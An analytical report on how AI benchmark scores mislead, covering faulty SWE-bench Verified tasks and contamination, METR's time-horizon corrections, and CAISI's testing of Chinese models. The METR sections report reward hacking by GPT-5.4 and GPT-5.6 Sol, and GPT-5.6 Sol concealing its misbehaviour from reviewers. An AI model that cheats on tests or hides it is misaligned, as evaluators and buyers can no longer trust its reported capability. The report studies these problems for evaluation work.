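Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 harder tasks that separate strong models better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. But some agents were still failing because they didn't have enough resources for the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's reviewers.

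Version 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more resources than they should need and then choosing limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. The team also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, devised the method and ran the calibration, and Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund the leaderboard runs with grants. The vendors were therefore somewhat involved in the benchmark, although the same limits apply to everyone and the team has published the data.

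The new version changed at least one close comparison. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly tied on version 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%. On version 4.0 they score 44.5% and 37.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard. Fable 5 used about twice as many tokens on version 3.0, so the longer time limit may have helped it more. Changes to the tasks or different effort settings could also explain the shift.

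Better limits don't reduce the uncertainty from having few tasks, and version 4.0 has only 66. A single run that scores 65% has a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 5.1 for 89 tasks. Opus 5.5 leads the table with 64.8% ± 3.1, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8% ± 2.9, but these margins again include only run-to-run variation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2%, and their full evaluations cost about $3,300 and $600, respectively.

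Terminal-Bench's version number now shows which old results remain valid. When the first digit changes, for example because the resources changed, evaluators have to rerun the agents. When the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved results, and when the third changes, they can keep the old scores. The current Terminal-Bench instructions already name version 4.1.0, so evaluators need to regrade results from 4.0 before comparing them with new ones.

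## Faulty tests and false successes: errors that a rerun repeats

The Terminal-Bench team could repair its 28 faulty tasks because someone had looked for the faults. If nobody has checked a benchmark's tasks, an independent evaluator who reruns it repeats its errors, and it is easy to mistake agreement between the evaluator's score and the vendor's for confirmation. Several outside parties had already rerun SWE-bench Verified by February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of its tasks.

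### OpenAI's audit of 138 hard tasks

OpenAI had put the benchmark together in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older collection, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

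It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 (%) | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't mention | 35.5 | 49 |
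| The tests check extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other | 5.1 | 7 |

One of the unfair tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests load that function by name, but the name isn't in the description given to the model. A model could fix the diagrams without using that name and still fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking anything.

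The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, so unfair tasks were likely to be among them. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share of faulty tasks could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. O3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, but they may be too easy.

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Vals AI measured 88.6% for Opus 4.8, so the model solved at least 25 of them. Either many of the faulty tasks are difficult but possible, or models use information that the task descriptions leave out.

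### What the models remembered

OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and its solution included it. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but together they are worth 6.2 points, and the vendors' scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than one point apart.

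Contamination means a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training, or can find them during the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its problems come from public projects that many vendors use as training data.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the reference solution and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer added, and a second judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks.

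The published examples are not equally convincing. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change from only a task's ID, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized the change. Given part of the problem's title, GPT-5.2 produced the right fix, including a check on the password that the title doesn't mention.

Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. OpenAI treats this as the model recalling the repair, but the repair deleted those lines. The lines were in the older public code, which a model receives with the task anyway. Opus 4.5 could have memorized them without seeing the repair.

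OpenAI gives no contamination rate for any of the three models and acknowledges that they probably differ in ability. The probes therefore show that contamination exists, but not how many points it added to each vendor's score, which a buyer would need to know to compare the models.

### How far to trust a vendor's audit

OpenAI had something to gain from dropping this benchmark. By the vendors' own figures, GPT-5.2 scored 0.9 points below Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 4.0 points above it on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended. However, OpenAI had curated the benchmark it was criticising, and its first example of contamination was its own model.

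The tasks are public, so anyone can check the individual faults OpenAI reported, for example by comparing the pylint description with its tests. The 59.4% figure is harder to check because it depends on the engineers' judgement of what counts as a serious fault.

The audit provides stronger evidence against SWE-bench Verified than for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, nearly twice the 16.4% it had established for Verified. Contamination, however, seems less severe on Pro. The same probes found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word.

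### IQuest-Coder and the later code history

A model can also find the answers while taking the test. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer of the coding model IQuest-Coder first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It had used an outdated test environment in which the project folders still contained later changes to the code, so the model could look up human repairs. The developer then reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, the figure given in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

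The scores of 81.4% and 76.2% differ by 26 tasks. The higher score would have put a fairly small open model first in the technical report's comparison, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, but with the lower score it ties with Gemini 3 Pro for fifth place.

An outside evaluator using the same environment could easily have confirmed the 81.4%. Outsiders discovered the problem by reading the developer's published transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did in each run. The mistake may well have been innocent, since the benchmark's own team had believed its software removed the later history. Epoch AI closed this loophole in its rebuilt version of the test.

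The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the technical report gives two versions of the model identical scores, including the 76.2%, on three benchmarks. Someone probably copied part of a row by mistake, in which case the score belongs to only one version.

### GPT-5.4: 13 hours or 6?

Reward hacking means getting credit from the scoring rule without doing the intended task. METR had to correct for reward hacking when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

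METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task on which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a six-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for six hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts.

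METR then fits a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For a task that takes a human *t* hours, the predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacks, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

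METR added GPT-5.4 to its results on 10 April 2026. According to OpenAI, the model's successes first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a correction that made its own model look weaker.

A fairly small number of runs can cause a drop of this size. If *b* is 1 and the estimate depends only on tasks that take a human 12 hours, a success rate of 52% gives a horizon of 13 hours, and a rate of 33% gives 6 hours. Reviewers could cause that drop by disqualifying only about one of the six runs on each task. The real fit uses tasks of many lengths, but the few long ones have a similar influence when a model solves nearly all the short ones.

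The correction also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 11 hours. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of it before the correction and far behind it afterwards. An independent evaluator who reran METR's tasks without reading the transcripts would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### When the scoring decision determines the result

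In June 2026 METR ran into a more extreme case with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
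|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | – |

A model that runs one task ten times might have four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, the resulting rate is too high. Discarding cheating runs also left no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several informative long tasks.

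Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who wants the work done as specified. But it can underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator's own setup may cause some of the cheating.

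OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Errors in the measured human times can also distort time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3, about as much as the correction to GPT-5.4. But an error in the human times changes every model's horizon in the same direction, so it distorts comparisons between models less than reward hacking, which some models do far more than others.

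*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An evaluator who doesn't check for cheating may therefore give the largest advantage to the models that cheat most.

### Would the project accept the repair?

A model can pass the tests without cheating and still produce code that people don't want to use. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four project maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept, reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

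The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models wrote in Epoch AI's runs. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. They accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24.2 points lower on average than the benchmark's, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

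The standard error of the adjusted gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches and has a standard error of its own of 6.8 points. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points, and the two gaps together imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been accepted. With those rates, the adjusted gap would be about 30 points if the true figure were two standard errors above 68%, and about 16 points if it were two below, so the gap is real but its size is less certain than its standard error suggests.

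Some patches passed the tests but left the reported bug unfixed or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. These flaws also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The study also used a single scaffold and no model newer than Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

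The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that *could* reject a correct solution, on tasks selected for their difficulty. METR checked whether particular rejected patches were any good, and a model can fail an unfair test because its code is wrong. The sample of 27 tasks is also small, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

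### Ways to catch these errors

Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find reward hacking and leaked answers, but it is slow, and reviewers can miss problems that the filters don't flag. A model may also hide what it is doing. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, and it worries that later models with fewer visible problems may have become better at avoiding detection. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning for that evaluation. An evaluator without such access sees less, so transcript review depends partly on the vendor.

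Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol follow this advice and show that the score depends more on how cheating is treated than on almost anything else.

Recall probes can show that a model knows an answer, but a failed probe doesn't rule it out. The questioner may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may use knowledge in its work that it can't recite. A questioner that knows the solution, as GPT-5 did, can also give hints by accident. Even if a model can quote a repair, it may not have needed that memory to solve the task.

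Fresh tasks keep answers out of the training data, at least until people publish solutions. They also have to get harder as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. New tasks are expensive to write and can contain mistakes, as FrontierMath's mathematics problems did. Keeping tasks secret, as evaluators do in held-out tests, makes contamination less likely but doesn't prevent reward hacking. METR's suite included private tasks, and GPT-5.4 still got credit for work it hadn't done.

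Human review can catch both unfair tests and bad solutions, but one round is rarely enough. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's second review found 82 faulty ones. The second group used o3's repeated failures to identify suspicious tasks. Other evaluators can save effort in the same way by first checking the tasks that strong models keep failing and those that a weak model unexpectedly solves. This won't find a test that accepts the same plausible but wrong solution from every model, because the scores won't look unusual.

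## DeepSeek V4 Pro tested by the US government: choice of tests and secret questions

Two organizations can report accurate scores and still disagree about how good a model is because they chose different tests. This happened with V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May. It found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

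CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed, contains science olympiad and research problems. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. The three mathematics tests come from high-school competitions.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
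|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
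| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |

CAISI ran V4 on its own cloud servers, which avoided the faulty copies that some API providers serve. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for temperature, output length, system prompt and reasoning. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those with unwelcome results. Suppose a vendor compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks, and the gaps between their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the vendor publishes only the ten benchmarks that most favor its own model, that model will appear to lead by more than two points on average, even though every published score is accurate.

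Fixing the list in advance doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing tests that it expects one side to fail. CAISI had tested older DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found them furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, so it knew their weak points when it chose the 2026 tests. It also had a good reason to add harder tests in those fields, since the best models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the old ones. CAISI gives no date or public record of its commitment, so outsiders can't verify it.

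### The two tests that both sides ran

DeepSeek and CAISI used only two of the same benchmarks, and these are the best place to check whether DeepSeek inflated its scores. The table compares the figures in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with CAISI's.

| Benchmark | Model | DeepSeek's report (%) | CAISI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | V4 Pro | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 91 |
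| SWE-bench Verified | V4 Pro | 80.6 | 73.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 |

CAISI's and DeepSeek's GPQA scores for V4 agree almost exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score is 7 points lower than DeepSeek's, with a standard error of 2.8. The z-test that Epoch AI used for GPQA gives *z* = 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The gap could still come from how each party ran the test. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. DeepSeek used its own scaffold with a bash tool and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a general-purpose agent from the Inspect software and a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens. This budget counts output tokens in full and unique input tokens at 23%, plus 2% of all input, including text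 that the scaffold resends. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens and reads 1,000 new ones in each turn would use it up after about 130 turns. V4 in its maximum reasoning mode may write much more than that per turn and run out sooner.

Opus 4.6 lost only about two points under CAISI's conditions. Either CAISI's setup suits V4 badly or DeepSeek's scaffold suits it unusually well, and these four figures aren't enough to tell which. The size of the standard error suggests that V4 attempted only about 250 of CAISI's 489 tasks, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest.

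CAISI's GPQA check can't settle this, because GPQA involves no tools. CAISI could also have checked its scaffold by running V4 on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek's tools and limits.

### Three tests that DeepSeek didn't report

The US government and DeepSeek disagree mostly about what to test. Even a seven-point error on SWE-bench Verified would explain only a small part of the disagreement. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's report includes none of these tests. V4 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests.

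DeepSeek doesn't appear to have picked only tests that V4 wins. Its report gives scores for both V4 and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, and V4 is behind on 13. It lists Opus 4.6 at 57.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, about four points above Anthropic's own figure, although a lower number would have made V4 look better. But most of the gaps between the two models are small, and the report includes no tests of hacking or abstract puzzles. A vendor can leave out such tests without bad intent, for example because it didn't train the model for them.

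DeepSeek's own conclusions are also more modest than the "two months" that CAISI derived from DeepSeek's data, so the two sides' estimates are closer than the headline comparison suggests. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimates that the model trails the best ones by "approximately 3 to 6 months" in reasoning. It also found that V4 approached the older Opus 4.5 in an internal test of coding work.

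CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 depends heavily on the newer tests. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for GPT-5 in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Four of those benchmarks are also on the list for V4:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 (%) | V4 Pro, May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

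V4 scores 3 to 11 points higher than GPT-5 on all four tests where CAISI's tables have scores for both models. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, especially for SWE-bench Verified. But if V4 is no better than GPT-5 overall, GPT-5 must score enough higher to offset this on the tests where those tables have no GPT-5 score.

### How CAISI turns nine scores into one

CAISI combines its results with a method inspired by item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar approach for that organisation's own index of model capabilities. CAISI gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

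*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

When a model's capability, *θ*, equals a task's difficulty, *δ*, its chance of success, *p*, is 50%. Its odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). When two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the method can compare models that took different tests. CAISI fits *θ* and *δ* to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts *θ* to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

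On this scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. V4 is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so its odds are lower by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4's odds are then 9/12.5 = 0.72, so its chance of success is 0.72/1.72 ≈ 42%. (CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds, which raises the factor from 12.5 to 14 and lowers V4's chance to 39%.) V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 199 points, so it would solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus solves half the time.

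The formula gives each model a single capability, *θ*, so the model with the higher *θ* should have the better chance on every task. V4's results don't fit this well, because it matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but is far behind in hacking, porting programs and abstract puzzles. Its score of 800 combines these uneven results, so a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work will learn more from the separate scores.

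*Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this version of the theory the Rasch model and explains that it relies on "sum scores". If all models attempt the same tasks, the number each model solves determines its *θ*, regardless of which ones it solves. An evaluator can therefore change the ranking by replacing fifty mathematics problems with fifty hacking exercises, even if the models stay the same.

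*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises the further difficulty that developers designed the standard methods for human exams, while AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' capabilities often form clusters. Six of CAISI's nine benchmarks together contain more than 1,100 tasks, and CAISI estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of at most 35 models.

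### Equal weight for unequal domains

CAISI gives each of the five domains the same weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each carry 20% of the weight, because each is the only benchmark in its domain. Each mathematics test would carry less than 7%. The three tests on which V4 does worst against Opus 4.6 would carry half the weight, though they are only a third of the nine benchmarks.

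A simple average of the scores shows the effect, though it isn't the index that CAISI calculates:

| Weighting | Average lead of Opus 4.6 over V4 (points) |
|---|---|
| All nine tests equal | 4.8 |
| All five domains equal | 7.7 |
| All domains equal, without abstract reasoning | 5.3 |

None of these weightings is the correct one. Weighting domains equally prevents three similar mathematics tests from dominating the result, but it gives a single puzzle test as much weight as all of software engineering. CAISI's full calculation also includes older benchmarks that some of the other models took, so the actual weights may differ from those above.

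V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is also less reliable than the others. CAISI ran only a subset of the exercises and estimated the rest with its statistical model, which relies on the assumption of a single capability. This partly estimated score represents the whole cyber domain in the table.

CAISI's 95% margin for V4 is ±28 points, which covers chance error but not the choice of benchmarks. Its results allow a rough conversion of points into months. If GPT-5 had about 800 points, scores rose by about 200 points in the roughly six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or 33 a month. At that rate, the margin is less than a month either way. DeepSeek estimates V4's lag at three to six months and CAISI at eight, a difference of two to five months, or about 70 to 170 points. A different but equally reasonable set of tests could plausibly move V4 that far.

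### What secret questions gain and cost

CAISI's list includes two held-out tests, PortBench and a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that a limited number of third parties may have seen. Contamination is less likely on these two tests, and V4 trails Opus 4.6 by more on them than on any other.

Contamination of the public tests could produce this pattern, but V4 might also just be worse at these kinds of tasks. The CTF-Archive-Diamond result supports the second explanation, because CAISI describes that test as public and V4 is almost as far behind on it. An evaluator would need public and secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty to distinguish between the two explanations. If V4 did much better on the public ones and Opus 4.6 did not, contamination would be the more likely cause.

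Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified persuaded people partly because anyone could read the faulty tasks, but CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench. In May it promised a longer one, but its July report added little beyond how the test is scored. The score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passed. PortBench is also small. V4's score of 43.8% has a standard error of 5.4 points, which implies at most about 84 tasks if CAISI calculated the error in the usual way. Opus 4.6 is probably better than V4 at this work, but the true difference could be from a few points to almost thirty.

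Secret questions can also leak during the test. When an evaluator sends a task to a closed model, the company that runs the model receives the full text and may store it. An employee could look up the evaluator's account, have experts solve the tasks and add the solutions to the training data. The tasks could also get into the training data by accident if the company trains on stored conversations. With PortBench, the evaluator can keep the hidden test cases private but has to send the model the program it is supposed to rewrite.

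CAISI reached the American models through cloud APIs and ran the Chinese ones on its own servers. This gave the companies serving the American models, but not DeepSeek, a chance to see the PortBench tasks, so any resulting leak would favor the American models.

CAISI's later scores show no obvious sign that the PortBench tasks leaked into Anthropic's training data. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench in May, and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% in July. Between the same two versions, the score on the public SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%. A leak should have raised the newer model's PortBench score, though with standard errors of about 4 points, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. An evaluator can reduce the risk of a leak by getting the vendor to agree not to store the prompts, and by replacing tasks after a few evaluations.

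### GLM-5.2 and the changing list

CAISI repeated the exercise two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capability is similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which amounts to a lag of about six months. The report also lists V4's scores, with standard errors:

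| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |

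On seven of the eight tests, the difference between V4 and GLM-5.2 is small enough to be chance. Yet CAISI rated V4 as comparable to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 as comparable to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking, which may explain some of this gap. But CAISI had also changed its list of tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, V4's worst test relative to Opus 4.6, and added ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. This change may explain part of the apparent reduction in lag from eight months to six. Publishing both models' positions on the old and new lists would show how much.

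Z.ai similarly rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did. The company placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Here the public test also supports a lower ranking, since GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 in CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI made some effort to get good results from the Chinese model. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results before continuing its tests. However, it tested the American models in this assessment with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capability. Customers normally get versions that refuse more requests, so CAISI's cyber scores may overstate the American models' lead for buyers.

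DeepSeek itself later published figures that support CAISI's view of the April model. In August it released an updated V4 Pro, and its table of results, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, includes the April version:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro, April (%) | V4 Pro, August (%) | GLM-5.2 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 | 46.2 | 58.0 |
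| CyberGym | 52.7 | 83.3 | – | 78.3 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 61.5 | 48.9 | 69.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

The April model is far behind on software and cyber tests that its original report didn't include. DeepSeek had a reason to let the April model look weak, because that makes the update more impressive, and Opus 4.8 is a stronger rival than Opus 4.6, which the earlier comparison used. Still, vendors rarely publish a score as low as 12.8% for their own model. The table also shows again that the gap between models depends heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.2 leads the April model by 33 points on DeepSWE, while CAISI found the two about equal on PortBench.

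CAISI's May finding of an eight-month lag applies only to the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, the August version beats Opus 4.8 on three of these four tests.

### An evaluator with a national interest

CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants American companies to win. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced the first DeepSeek evaluation in a press release titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the evaluation under an order in President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also tells it to assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems.

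A critic can fairly object that CAISI has as strong a preference about the result as the vendor does. Commercial conflicts of interest raise the same problem, but here the pressure comes from CAISI's own superiors. CAISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with the American companies, because they cooperate with it voluntarily.

Some of CAISI's findings went against that interest, which makes it unlikely that the agency invented results to please its minister. In September 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It also published the mathematics scores on which V4 beats Opus 4.6, and in July it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

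National interest could influence an evaluation without anyone changing a score. Officials can affect which models CAISI tests, which domains it includes and what the headline says, and they can decide whether the public sees the result. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports. CAISI still published two assessments of Chinese models in July. By November it had stopped publishing, had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the government could alter or suppress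 findings in deference to the tech industry.

Members of Congress want CAISI to resume publishing the reports, partly because of national rivalry. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones (Budd, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

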